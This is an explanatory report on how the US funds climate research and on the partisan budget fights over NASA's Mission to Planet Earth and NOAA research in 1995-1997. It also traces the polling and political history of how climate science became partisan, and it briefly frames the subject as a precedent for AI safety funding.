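# Partisan fights over US climate research budgets and what they imply for AI safety funding

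## How does the US government pay for climate research?

Climate research in the United States depends heavily on federal money, which pays for satellites that measure ice sheets and carbon dioxide, laboratories that build climate models, and grants to university scientists. The government has funded such work since at least the early 1970s, according to *Federal Climate Change Funding from FY2008 to FY2014*, a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Since 1995, members of Congress and several administrations have tried to cut this funding, especially at NASA and at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service and several research laboratories. AI safety research also studies a hazard and now draws on public money, so it may face similar attempts to cut its funding.

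In these disputes, a "cut" can be a reduction that a president requests, a committee votes for, Congress enacts, or an agency makes by leaving money unspent. Many of the most alarming percentages come from presidential requests and committee votes, which do not by themselves reduce funding.

### One budget line through the year

The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch 2023) explains that under the Constitution, no money can leave the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit a set sum for a set purpose. Congress makes appropriations every year, and each chamber has 12 subcommittees that each draft one bill. The Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill now funds NASA, NOAA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards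 and Technology (NIST).

NASA's Science account, which pays for Earth science, planetary missions and astronomy, is a convenient budget line to follow. Congress gave it $7,795 million for FY2023. The Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* gives the figure for FY2024.

Early in the budget process, and out of public view, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, tells each department how much it may request in a document called a "passback". In the FY2026 passback, OMB (2025) allowed NOAA to request $4.456 billion, $1.672 billion below the 2025 enacted level. This decision shaped a budget proposal but did not by itself change what NOAA could spend.

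The president then sends Congress a budget request, a spending plan with no legal force. The request is legally due by the first Monday in February, but presidents sometimes miss that deadline. The FY2027 request came out on 3 April 2026. For FY2024, the president asked for $8,261 million for NASA Science, a rise of 6 per cent.

Congress then works on two kinds of bill, authorizations and appropriations. An authorization sets up a programme or recommends a ceiling on its funding, and it comes from a committee that oversees the subject, such as the House Science Committee. Only an appropriations bill provides money. Congress need not fund what it has authorized, and it can keep funding a programme whose authorization has lapsed. An appropriations subcommittee studies the budget request, holds hearings, drafts the bill and sends it to the full Appropriations Committee, which attaches a written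 report on how agencies should use the funds. The report is not law, but agencies tend to follow it. For FY2024, the bill introduced in the House proposed $7,380 million for NASA Science, and the Senate committee's version proposed $7,341 million.

In the House, the Rules Committee decides which amendments get a floor vote. In the Senate, ending debate takes 60 of 100 votes, so a spending bill usually needs support from both parties. The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society that campaigns for research funding, described the House process as highly partisan and the Senate's as more bipartisan (AGU, 2025). A harsh House bill is therefore weak evidence of what will become law.

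The House and Senate must pass the same text. They either appoint a conference committee to negotiate it or send amendments back and forth until they agree. The president then signs or vetoes the bill. The amount in the signed law is called the enacted level. For NASA Science in FY2024 it was $7,334 million, a 6 per cent cut from the previous year, although the president had requested a 6 per cent increase.

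Congress usually passes its regular appropriations bills late. Between FY1977 and the time Saturno and Lynch wrote, it had finished all of them before the fiscal year began only four times, most recently for FY1997. When it is late, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that normally funds agencies at the previous year's rate. If it doesn't, the affected agencies must halt most of their work. Sometimes the stopgap lasts all year, as in FY2025, when it held NASA Science at $7,334 million. The Congressional Research Service could not list a separate Earth science figure for that year because the law did not specify one.

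The Congressional Research Service (2026) compares the president's request for NASA's FY2026 budget with the House and Senate committee bills, the enacted law and a proposed authorization. Only the enacted law provided money. The others indicate what the president or a committee wanted.

After enactment, OMB releases the money to the agency, a step called apportionment, and the agency files an operating or spending plan that divides each account among its programmes. For FY2026, OpenOMB, a website that publishes apportionments, lists $7,250 million for NASA Science. NASA later added $40.7 million from its Exploration account, under an operating plan that received congressional concurrence in July 2026. Such plans can be very late. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President’s Budget Request* (2026) reports that NASA released its FY2025 spending plan on 18 March 2026, more than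 five months after that fiscal year ended. The agency then signs contracts and awards grants, which budget officials call obligations, and the Treasury pays the bills as they fall due. These payments, called outlays, can come years after the appropriation.

A cut at this stage takes away money that Congress has already provided. Agencies must commit appropriated funds except in limited circumstances. To cancel those funds, a president needs Congress to enact a rescission into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Appropriations Process* (2016). Withholding or delaying the money without such a law is impoundment. There are also softer methods. In its FY2026 passback, OMB told the Commerce Department, NOAA's parent, to use whatever flexibility it had to align its 2025 operating plans with the cuts proposed for 2026. House Science Committee Democrats (2026)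 allege that NASA likewise acted as though the FY2026 request were law, which NASA's leaders denied.

### A research programme with no budget

The federal budget has no single line for climate research. The closest equivalent is the US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP), which Congress established in the Global Change Research Act of 1990. The act calls for a coordinated federal research plan and a scientific assessment of global change at least every four years.

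The 15 member agencies of the U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP) each pay for research out of their own appropriations. USGCRP has no central budget and no authority over the agencies' budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025). Each agency runs its own projects and decides which of them to report as contributions to the program. It might not label them as USGCRP work in the budget documents it sends to Congress. The agencies shared the cost of a small coordination office, which spent $8.1 million in FY2020 and relied mostly on contractors, until the administration reportedly cancelled the contract in April 2025.

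USGCRP's annual report adds up the agencies' figures in a table called a budget crosscut. The Congressional Research Service converted these figures into constant 2023 dollars. The shares and the row for other agencies below were calculated from the converted figures.

| Millions of 2023 dollars | FY1990 | FY2000 | FY2010 | FY2020 | FY2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 763 | 1,589 | 1,350 | 1,597 | 1,774 |
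| NSF | 86 | 255 | 384 | 267 | 836 |
| Commerce (NOAA and NIST) | 28 | 91 | 434 | 333 | 588 |
| Energy | 78 | 154 | 205 | 278 | 380 |
| Other agencies | 73 | 202 | 295 | 202 | 669 |
| Total | 1,028 | 2,291 | 2,668 | 2,677 | 4,247 |
| NASA's share | 74% | 69% | 51% | 60% | 42% |

Reported spending roughly quadrupled over the 33 years. NASA's contribution more than doubled, but its share fell from about three quarters to about two fifths because other agencies' contributions grew faster. These figures cover only selected years, so they don't show any swings in between.

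Some of the growth may also be due to labelling. Between FY2020 and FY2021, NSF's reported contribution rose from $267 million to $709 million and the Interior Department's from $41 million to $222 million. Research programmes seldom grow that fast in a single year, so the agencies probably changed what they counted. Even the figures for a completed year can change slightly. For FY2023, the U.S. Global Change Research Program's *Our Changing Planet* (2024) puts NASA at $1,814 million and NSF at $792 million, compared with $1,774 million and $836 million in the table above. Nobody has published a crosscut of enacted funding for any later year.

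Omissions are a larger problem. The Defense Department has not reported a figure in recent years. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the crosscut omits the cost of observing networks such as satellite systems. USGCRP describes a narrower exclusion, saying that agencies typically leave out satellites and ground networks that they first built for operational purposes, such as NOAA's weather satellites, even where climate scientists depend on the data. NASA's contribution presumably does include research satellites, because it is close to the size of the agency's whole Earth science budget.

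The sums excluded from the crosscut are large. The Space Foundation's *NOAA Space-Based and Related Systems FY 2017 Budget Comparison* (2016) puts NOAA's satellite purchases at about $2.16 billion in FY2016. That is about four fifths of what all agencies together reported to the crosscut for FY2020, not adjusted for inflation. NOAA's planned next generation of geostationary satellites, GeoXO, was to cost $19.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NOAA’s Geostationary Extended Observations (GeoXO) Satellite Program and Issues for Congress*. A cut to one of these systems could badly damage the climate record without appearing in the crosscut.

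### Why "climate research" is hard to count

OMB has published a wider tally of climate spending, and people often cite its totals in political arguments. The FY2017 total was $13.2 billion in proposed funding, including about $9.0 billion for clean energy technology, $1.4 billion for international assistance, and $2.8 billion for science. Citing the full total as funding for climate research overstates that funding nearly fivefold.

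The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tried to find out how much of this money went to programmes that exist because of climate change. GAO's *Climate Change* (2018) examined the budget documents of six agencies that accounted for 89 per cent of the funding OMB had reported for 2014. Auditors searched programme descriptions for terms such as "climate change" and "renewable energy", then sorted the programmes by stated purpose. They judged that climate change was the main focus of 18 of the 533 programmes. Those 18 accounted for about $632 million of proposed FY2017 funding, or 6 per cent of the climate money attributed to the six agencies.

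The other 515 had several purposes. Of these, 331 were clean energy programmes, which had aims such as cheaper power and less dependence on foreign fuel. Another 137 did scientific work that also served areas such as weather forecasting or the study of coastal ecosystems. The remaining 47 were a mixture, including adaptation and foreign assistance.

The 6 per cent figure can mislead because its denominator is mostly energy technology. The same $632 million is about 23 per cent of OMB's science category alone. The count also depends on how agencies describe themselves. GAO found no programme at NSF with climate as its primary purpose, although NSF reports hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the crosscut. GAO also warned that its results do not extend to agencies outside the six it examined.

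Still, the finding explains much of how the budget fights work. A legislator who wants to defund climate research cannot strike out a budget line with that name. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2013 that Congress appropriates most climate-related money as part of larger accounts, so neither the bills nor the committee reports directly identify it. Opponents therefore have to target particular offices and missions, and supporters can answer that those offices also forecast storms or help farmers. Official totals have also become scarcer. As of January 2026, GAO had seen no climate funding report from OMB to Congress since GAO published its own study in April 2018.

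### The two main targets

NASA's Earth Science Division is the largest target in the budget fights. It builds and operates satellites that observe the planet, and it funds the scientists who interpret the data. In the 1990s this work was called Mission to Planet Earth. Nine of the 18 programmes on GAO's list were NASA missions, including the Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2, which measures carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

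Missions like these are vulnerable to yearly budget decisions because they take so long to build. ICESat-2, a satellite for measuring the thickness of polar ice, appears in GAO's table every year from FY2010 to FY2017, at a total of about $930 million. It was still under development at the end of that period and had not yet returned any data. A funding cut in any of those eight years could have delayed or ended it.

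The division had about $2.15 billion in FY2026. Hill Heat's *A Review of the President’s Budget Request* (2026) reports that the administration asked for $1.02 billion for FY2027, a cut of 52.6 per cent. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee released a CJS bill. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) says the bill "rejects some of the most damaging elements" of the request for NASA, NOAA and NSF. The Senate had not yet acted, and neither the committee's figures nor the president's had legal force.

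The other main target is NOAA's Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research, known as NOAA Research or OAR, which runs the agency's research laboratories. It is much smaller than NASA's division, but it has a budget line called Climate Research. That line was the biggest of GAO's 18 programmes, with $189.9 million proposed for FY2017. It pays for long-term observation of the atmosphere and oceans, computer models, and regional climate information that local planners use. Much of NOAA's other climate work is in programmes mainly meant to forecast weather and severe storms, so a cut aimed at climate science there can also weaken the research behind storm warnings.

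## What happened when Congress tried to cut climate research in 1995–1997?

Between 1995 and 1997, House Republicans twice tried to cut the budget of Mission to Planet Earth, NASA's Earth observation programme, by about a quarter. Both times, House and Senate negotiators settled on a much smaller cut. The programme had also been a target for cuts in 1991, before climate research clearly divided the parties.

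### The space station vote of 1991

In June 1991 the House Appropriations Committee removed nearly all the money for Space Station Freedom, an orbiting laboratory NASA was designing, from its FY1992 bill. Jim Chapman, a Texas Democrat, and Bill Lowery, a California Republican, offered an amendment to restore $1.9 billion, mostly by taking money from other NASA programmes. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *1991 Scorecard Vote* (1991), part of the environmental group's ratings of members of Congress, the amendment cut $145 million, or 18 per cent, from what the committee had approved for Mission to Planet Earth.

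The House passed the amendment by 240 votes to 173. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Saves Plan for Space Station* (1991), 133 Republicans and 107 Democrats voted for it, while 27 Republicans, 145 Democrats and one independent voted against. Of those voting, 83 per cent of Republicans supported it, compared with 42 per cent of Democrats.

The gap probably had little to do with climate science. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, lobbied hard for the station, and its critics complained that it would crowd out social programmes and smaller scientific projects. Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who led the attempt to cut Mission to Planet Earth four years later, spoke in favour of the station, as did George Brown, a California Democrat who later became one of Mission to Planet Earth's main defenders. Local jobs mattered too. California and Texas supplied 56 of the votes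 for the station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Fought to Save Space Station*.

The amendment also held NASA's total budget at its 1991 level, so other programmes mainly lost increases that Bush had requested. Mission to Planet Earth was an easy target because it needed a growing budget when NASA's total budget was no longer growing.

### The FY1996 fight

The 1994 elections gave Republicans control of the House for the first time in 40 years. In May 1995 the House Budget Committee published a plan to balance the federal budget by FY2002, with $1.4 trillion in cuts to projected spending and $360 billion in tax cuts. According to *House Budget Plan Axes DOE, DOC, OTA; Protects “Basic Science”* (1995), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP) science policy newsletter FYI, the plan would cut NASA's budget from more than $14 billion to $11.7 billion by FY2000 while keeping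 all of the space station's funding. It would save $2.7 billion by shrinking Mission to Planet Earth. Walker, who now chaired the House Science Committee, presented the plan's science provisions to the press. The plan set targets for other committees but did not itself change any agency's funding.

For FY1996, President Clinton requested $1,341.1 million for Mission to Planet Earth, almost exactly what it had received the year before. The House appropriations subcommittee for NASA, led by the California Republican Jerry Lewis, first targeted other programmes. It proposed ending or sharply reducing Cassini, a Saturn probe, and SOFIA, an airborne telescope. It also proposed closing NASA's Goddard, Langley and Marshall centres.

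A week later, on 18 July, Lewis persuaded the full committee to restore the centres and fund both missions, along with Gravity Probe B, a satellite for testing Einstein's theory of relativity. To pay for part of this, he cut $332.6 million from Mission to Planet Earth. Lewis said his aim had been to make NASA face budget realities, AIP's FYI reported in *NASA Funding Bill Advances* (1995). The committee also saved $6 million by ending NASA's support for an Earth science information consortium, which brought the total cut to $338.6 million, according to *House Appropriations Committee Report Language on NASA* (AIP's FYI, 1995). The committee gave NASA until 31 August to submit a smaller programme.

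Senators from both parties resisted. Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funded NASA, promised to fight for more money. Larry Pressler of South Dakota, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said Mission to Planet Earth might be NASA's "most important and relevant program". He also said he would strongly oppose sacrificing it to pay for the space station.

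In September the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a much smaller cut of $61 million, nearly all of it from the data system for the Earth Observing System (EOS), the group of satellites at the centre of the programme. *Senate Appropriations Committee Sends FY 1996 NASA Budget to Floor* (AIP's FYI, 1995) quotes the committee's reasoning. A National Academy of Sciences review had endorsed the programme's goals but recommended major changes to the data system, so the committee thought it could freeze spending there without much harm to the science.

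The House and Senate negotiators reached a figure much closer to the Senate's:

| FY1996, Mission to Planet Earth | Millions of dollars | Cut from request |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | 1,341.1 | – |
| House committee, July 1995 | 1,002.5 | 338.6 (25%) |
| Senate committee, September 1995 | 1,280.1 | 61.0 (5%) |
| Conference agreement, November 1995 | 1,260.0 | 81.1 (6%) |

These figures help explain a discrepancy in later coverage. *Scientists Support Earth Observing System at House Science Hearing*, published by AIP's FYI in March 1996, put the cut proposed by House appropriators at $80 million. That is far below the House committee's figure but almost exactly matches the conference agreement, so FYI probably attributed the negotiated cut to the House alone. Aviation Week's *NASA gets $13.813 billion in appropriations conference* correctly separates the two cuts, giving $75 million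 in the negotiated agreement and almost $339 million in the House bill. Its $75 million leaves out the separate $6 million cut to the information consortium.

On 29 November the House rejected the conference agreement on the bill by 216 votes to 208 because members wanted more money for veterans' programmes. *It's Not Over* (AIP FYI, 1995) adds that the White House wanted another $1.6 billion in the bill before Clinton would sign it. NASA still had no final budget in mid-March 1996, more than five months into the fiscal year.

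The final law gave $5,928.9 million to the NASA account that contained Mission to Planet Earth and also paid for space science and aeronautics, according to AIP's FYI. That was $83 million more than in the rejected agreement. Mission to Planet Earth therefore probably received close to the $1,260 million that negotiators had agreed for FY1996, but the account total doesn't show the programme's share.

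NOAA's much smaller climate programme seems to have lost a far larger share of its request than NASA's did. In their *Democratic Views and Estimates on the Budget* (1996), House Science Committee Democrats wrote that negotiators had cut NOAA's climate change programmes by 36 per cent from a request of $90 million and banned the agency from long-term research on global warming. The document calls this the FY1997 agreement, but it dates from March 1996, so it must mean FY1996. The comparison with NASA depends on the document's figures, and the document is openly partisan.

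### Walker's case for the cut

Walker gave his reasons in the Congressional Record (1995) when he introduced a NASA authorization that would cut Mission to Planet Earth by $324 million. He wanted NASA to concentrate on basic science, such as astronomy and planetary exploration, and he classed much of the Earth programme as applied work. He cited a government estimate that EOS would cost $33 billion by completion. He also argued that private companies were starting to sell satellite data, so NASA might be able to buy what it needed and should avoid competing with them. His bill would still have allowed the programme more than $1 billion for the year.

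The concern about cost was reasonable. NASA's budget was shrinking, and the National Academy reviewers also wanted a simpler data system. Walker's argument about the volume of data was much weaker. NASA expected to collect about 766,550 gigabytes a year. He divided this among 10,000 potential users and concluded that each would have to analyse 76.6 gigabytes, when a new personal computer's hard drive held about 0.9. But researchers take only the data they need from an archive.

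Brown also disputed the distinction between basic and applied science, saying in the Congressional Record (1996) that after decades of work on science policy he could not find a boundary between them.

The order of events also weakened Walker's case. According to the committee's Democrats, he admitted proposing cuts before the National Academy had finished its review, and said private conversations had convinced him that the reviewers would recommend restructuring the programme. The reviewers did recommend changes to the data system, but supported the programme's scientific priorities. The Democrats wrote that Walker then proposed a new task force to set different priorities, with Republicans choosing six of its nine members.

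In March 1996 Walker held a hearing on EOS and complained that people kept speculating about his motives. He said he supported the best affordable research on "the fundamental physics of global climate". The seven witnesses on one panel disagreed about how to interpret the evidence on warming, but all wanted more data. Patrick Michaels and Robert Balling, both prominent sceptics about dangerous warming, nonetheless defended the value of EOS satellite observations. Richard Lindzen of MIT, another sceptic, complained that EOS did not focus on specific questions.

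### Hearings on scientific integrity

In 1995 the House Science Committee's energy and environment subcommittee, chaired by the California Republican Dana Rohrabacher, held three hearings on the science behind federal regulation, under the title "Scientific Integrity and Public Trust" (*Summary of Activities of the Committee on Science*, 1997). One covered damage to the ozone layer, another climate models, and the third the health risks of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Critics at the hearings alleged that scientists had exaggerated the dangers in all three cases to support regulation, and that dissenting views had been ignored or suppressed.

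Brown published a rebuttal in October 1996, which the committee's Democrats summarized in *Brown Releases Report on Fringe Science* (1996). His staff compared the charges with the witnesses' evidence and found no credible support for the claims of misconduct. Brown also accused the Republican majority of treating Congress as a court that could decide scientific truth.

He objected in particular to their definition of "sound science". As he described it, they wanted empirical proof of harm before the government could regulate, which would rule out evidence from computer models. That standard would make it almost impossible to prevent environmental damage. It also seemed inconsistent with cuts to a satellite programme whose main purpose was to collect observations.

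One witness from the dioxin hearing objected to Brown's report in an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He said Brown had labelled him a fringe scientist even though his testimony quoted or paraphrased the Environmental Protection Agency's own Science Advisory Board. He also pointed out that the report had appeared two weeks before an election. His complaint about the label is fair, but it doesn't rebut Brown's findings about the climate hearing.

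In 1995, Congress also closed its own Office of Technology Assessment, which studied scientific and technological questions for members of both parties. One of the office's analysts had testified at a hearing on NASA's budget that March. The House budget plan called for abolishing the office. In August, when a reporter asked Walker about a glimmer of hope for it, he replied that it was "not much of a glimmer", according to *Walker* (AIP's FYI, 1995). The office closed at the end of September.

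### The second attempt and the call for abolition

In April 1996 the House Science Committee voted 24 to 19 to approve an authorization bill for FY1997. The bill would have cut $373.7 million from the roughly $1.4 billion requested for Mission to Planet Earth, while adding $310 million to space science. A week earlier James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the space subcommittee, had told space scientists that Congress would treat them far better than the White House budget office had.

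NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, opposed both changes. *House Appropriators Consider NASA FY 1997 Budget* (AIP's FYI, 1996) describes his testimony the day after the vote. He said he did not want the extra money for space science because NASA was still looking for savings there. He warned that cutting $373.7 million from Mission to Planet Earth even once would delay measurements and raise later costs, and that NASA would need a fundamentally different policy if Congress repeated the cut every year. Above all, he asked for stability after what he called "cut after cut, change after change".

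These authorization bills could achieve little by themselves. The House passed the previous year's bill by 248 votes to 161 in October 1995, but the Senate never acted on it. Brown called the House debate "largely symbolic" in the Congressional Record (1995) because appropriators had already made the real funding decisions.

In June 1996 the House Appropriations Committee proposed a smaller cut of $220 million. According to *House Appropriations Committee Report Language* (AIP's FYI, 1996), Mission to Planet Earth was the only programme in NASA's science, aeronautics and technology account for which the committee specified a significant reduction. The committee also told NASA to spend $13 million of the programme's remaining money on the American Museum of Natural History in New York, including work on its Hall of the Universe. It also gave instructions for a satellite imagery project in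 Cayuga County, New York, in the district of a Republican member of the appropriations subcommittee.

The House and Senate negotiators then dropped almost all of the cut. In September, their only specific cut to Mission to Planet Earth was $5 million from an education programme called GLOBE. *Congress Prepares to Vote on Final FY 1997 NASA Budget* (AIP's FYI, 1996) reports that they also took $95 million from the wider account and left NASA to decide how to absorb it. Mission to Planet Earth ended up with about $1.36 billion for FY1997, roughly 3 per cent below the request.

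NASA asked for $1.42 billion for FY1998. Rohrabacher, the new chairman of the space subcommittee, held a hearing on the request in March 1997. *Witness Calls for Abolishment of Mission to Planet Earth* (AIP FYI, 1997) reports that he added a last-minute witness, Edward Hudgins of the Cato Institute. Hudgins called for abolishing the programme, which he described as "a bogus issue based on bad science". When Democrats complained about the short notice, Rohrabacher agreed that they had a point.

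Hudgins wanted the federal government to withdraw from civilian space activity and eventually from all science, not just climate research. Steven Wofsy, a Harvard scientist who chaired an advisory committee for the programme, said Hudgins had no evidence for his charge that politics was driving the research. William Townsend, the NASA official in charge, explained that the programme also studied natural hazards, land use, the ozone layer and seasonal climate.

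Rohrabacher's position was less extreme than his witness's. He had once called the theory of global warming "at worst...liberal claptrap", but he said he supported research into how the planet works. He questioned why Mission to Planet Earth should get a 4 per cent increase while NASA's total budget was falling. He also supported the space station, and many aerospace companies operated in his district.

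### How much damage did the cuts do?

The budget fights had a limited visible effect on the Earth Observing System. NASA had already been redesigning it for years because of concerns about its cost, the size of its spacecraft and the complexity of its data system. Townsend told the 1997 hearing that expected costs through 2000 had fallen by more than 60 per cent from earlier projections. The final FY1996 and FY1997 cuts were far too small to account for most of that reduction.

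The clearest link is to the data system, which senators chose as the place to save money in FY1996. Negotiators kept a cut of similar size but let NASA spread most of it across the programme. The National Academy had recommended changes to the system, so NASA might have scaled it back even without the cut.

The long budget dispute also slowed spending. When appropriators asked in 1996 why Mission to Planet Earth had unspent money, NASA officials blamed permit delays, staff furloughs during government shutdowns, and a series of continuing resolutions. Some members of Congress could take the unspent money as evidence that the programme had too much, even though Congress had helped cause the delay.

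The final budgets largely avoided the most serious predicted consequences. In June 1995 Goldin warned that the proposed $2.7 billion cut would turn a connected set of observations into "a series of disconnected and fundamentally less effective measurements". Townsend still expected the first major EOS satellite to launch in 1998. He told the 1997 hearing that a new cut of about $300 million would substantially delay the full set of instruments.

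### Deficit reduction or hostility to climate science?

There is good evidence that Republicans were looking for savings well beyond climate research. Brown calculated that their budget plan would cut civilian research under the Science Committee's jurisdiction by about 24 per cent by FY2000, before accounting for inflation. *Brown Blasts Republican Cuts in Science and Technology Spending* (AIP's FYI, 1995) reports that the technology subcommittee's programmes would have lost 73 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for energy and environment and 20 per cent for space, so programmes that helped industry develop technology were an even bigger target. Clinton had also cut NASA's long-term budget by about $5 billion in January 1995.

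But deficit reduction does not explain why the House singled out Mission to Planet Earth. In FY1996 Lewis used the money he cut from it to help restore other NASA projects. The FY1997 authorization would have given space science 83 cents for every dollar it took from Earth science. These choices show a preference for space exploration over Earth observation. The Earth programme's size also made it a convenient source of money, as it had been in 1991.

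Some members' hostility to environmental research also played a part. Rohrabacher's remarks and hearings questioned whether the science was honest, which is a separate complaint from its cost. The ban on NOAA's long-term warming research, if the Democrats described it correctly, is even harder to explain as a way to save money, because Congress could have cut NOAA's budget without banning a subject. The Democrats also claimed that the 1995 authorization would have cut environmental research at nearly three times the rate of other federal research.

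Opposition to regulation was probably one source of this hostility. In the National Research Council's *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (1996), Harlan Watson, who worked for the House Science Committee, said most of the new members were very conservative and believed in minimal government regulation. Such members had a reason to distrust research that might justify new rules, even when its immediate purpose was only to collect data. That reason grew stronger in 1997, as countries negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and its opponents campaigned against limits on greenhouse gas emissions.

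## Why did climate research become a partisan matter?

Climate research became a partisan issue mainly because its findings supported limits on fossil fuels. Industry groups and conservative think tanks fought those limits partly by attacking the science, and many Republican leaders began making the same attacks in the 1990s. Scholars disagree about how much of the split came from this campaign, how much came from wider hostility between the parties, and whether environmental groups made it worse by siding with Democrats.

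### From a finding to a budget cut

Measuring ocean temperature is scientific work, but the results can affect the case for government action. If burning fossil fuels warms the oceans, the obvious remedy is to burn less, and governments can bring that about through taxes, emission limits or subsidies for other kinds of energy. Coal and oil companies would lose money from such policies, and people who believe in small government tend to dislike them even if they have no financial stake.

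Opponents of climate regulation can accept that climate change is harmful and argue that preventing the harm costs too much, but then they have to persuade voters of that. Disputing the harm itself is often easier, because without harm there is no need for regulation. Once opponents believe that the findings are wrong or dishonest, they have little reason to fund more research. Cutting the research budget then looks like a way to save money and weaken the case for regulation.

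The sociologist Riley Dunlap, who has spent much of his career studying this pattern, describes the Republican "war on science" as largely an effort to "deny, defund, and eliminate" research on the harm that industry does to health and the environment. He and the sociologist Aaron McCright call it "anti-reflexivity". In their terms, a reflexive society examines the damage its economy does and changes course, and an anti-reflexive movement tries to prevent that.

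The Reagan administration and its allies first attacked environmental regulations and the Environmental Protection Agency directly, according to *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity*, a literature review by Swanson (2026). Public support for environmental protection stayed strong through the 1980s, so the conservative movement turned to undermining the research that justified the regulations.

Opponents of regulation do not always oppose research, and can ask for more of it to postpone regulation. President George H. W. Bush signed the Global Change Research Act in 1990 while his administration resisted binding limits on emissions. Even some sceptics about dangerous warming defended NASA's satellites at Walker's 1996 hearing. Research is most vulnerable when its opponents think they already know what it will find and who will use it.

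### When the parties moved apart

Jeffrey Heninger's report *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* compiles much of the relevant polling. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. The figures in the table below come from the part that AI Impacts published as *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*.

| Survey and subject | Period | Gap between Democrats and Republicans |
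|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey: too little environmental spending | Mid-to-late 1970s | About 10 percentage points |
| General Social Survey: same question | End of the 1980s | Little or none |
| Gallup: environmental concern | 1997 | 15 points |
| Gallup: similar questions | 2021 | Over 50 points |
| Pew: climate change as a top priority for government | 2023 | 46 points |

The questions differ, so the rows do not form one continuous series. The General Social Survey, which has asked thousands of Americans about public spending since the 1970s, gives the best evidence of when the change began. During the 1980s, support for environmental spending rose faster among Republicans than among Democrats, until the gap closed. In the 1990s and 2000s, Democrats' support stayed roughly constant while Republicans' fell steeply. Some of that fall may reflect a general turn against government spending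 in the early 1990s.

By 2010, liberals and conservatives were deeply divided on global warming. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* cites a Gallup survey of 1,014 adults from that year in which 74 per cent of liberals, but only 30 per cent of conservatives, agreed that the effects of global warming had already begun. Republicans also disagreed among themselves. In October 2013, 25 per cent of Republicans in the Tea Party, a movement against taxes and federal spending, said there was solid evidence of warming, compared with 61 per cent of other Republicans.

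That division among Republicans has lasted. Swanson reports a 2024 Yale survey in which 46 per cent of liberal and moderate Republicans thought clean energy should be a high priority for the president and Congress, compared with 26 per cent of conservative Republicans. Among Democrats, the figures were 93 per cent for liberals and 87 per cent for moderates and conservatives.

Congress also divided along party lines. Democrats have averaged higher scores than Republicans in the League of Conservation Voters' ratings since the 1970s, and the gap grew sharply in the 1990s. The League chooses which votes to count and has reason to choose contested ones, so its scores probably exaggerate the distance between the parties.

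Votes on individual bills fit the same pattern. In 1990 the Senate passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act by 89 votes to 11. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour. The comparison is imperfect because a cap on carbon dioxide affects much more of the economy than limits on the pollutants that cause smog and acid rain.

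### Kyoto and the Byrd–Hagel resolution

Climate regulation became a real possibility over about ten years. *The Climate Change Denial Campaign*, by Dunlap and McCright, starts in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate during a severe drought that human activities were already warming the planet. Two years later, the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, largely confirmed this. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed to a climate treaty that set no binding limits on emissions, and President George H. W. Bush signed it.

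President Clinton then proposed a broad tax on energy in 1993. The House passed it without a single Republican vote, and the Senate dropped it. In the spring of 1995, governments meeting in Berlin agreed to negotiate binding emissions limits for industrialized countries. Those talks produced the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, which would have required the United States to cut its emissions to an average of 7 per cent below their 1990 level between 2008 and 2012.

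On 25 July 1997, while negotiators were still working on the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The resolution opposed signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound industrialized countries without also setting commitments for developing countries over the same period. It had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The Kyoto Protocol set no emission limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never submitted it for ratification.

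McCright and Dunlap (2003), in *Defeating Kyoto*, argue that the conservative movement was a major reason the United States did not ratify the protocol. That is hard to accept without qualification, because the vote was unanimous and many Democrats had their own reasons to support the resolution, such as jobs in coal and car manufacturing. Elsasser and Dunlap (2013) also blame the campaign against climate science for the failure of climate policy, but acknowledge other causes, including conflicts of interest between rich and poor countries and weak leadership by Democrats.

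The public argument over Kyoto pushed voters apart. Clinton campaigned for a treaty in the autumn of 1997, and Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the debate. They reported in a 2000 paper that overall opinion had barely moved but the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans had widened.

The partisan divide began before Kyoto. Republican support for environmental spending had already been falling for several years, and in 1995 the House tried to cut Mission to Planet Earth by a quarter. The Republican position was still unsettled after Kyoto. George W. Bush opposed the protocol in his 2000 presidential campaign but promised a law limiting carbon dioxide from power plants. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, he dropped the promise less than two months after taking office, saying it would cost too much.

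### Industry and the think tanks

Sociologists have documented the campaign against climate science in detail. McCright and Dunlap (2000), in *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, analysed what conservative think tanks published about warming in the 1990s and found three recurring arguments: that the evidence was weak or wrong, that warming would do more good than harm, and that the proposed policies would be worse than the problem. Only the last is about regulation, while the other two gave opponents of regulation reasons to question the research.

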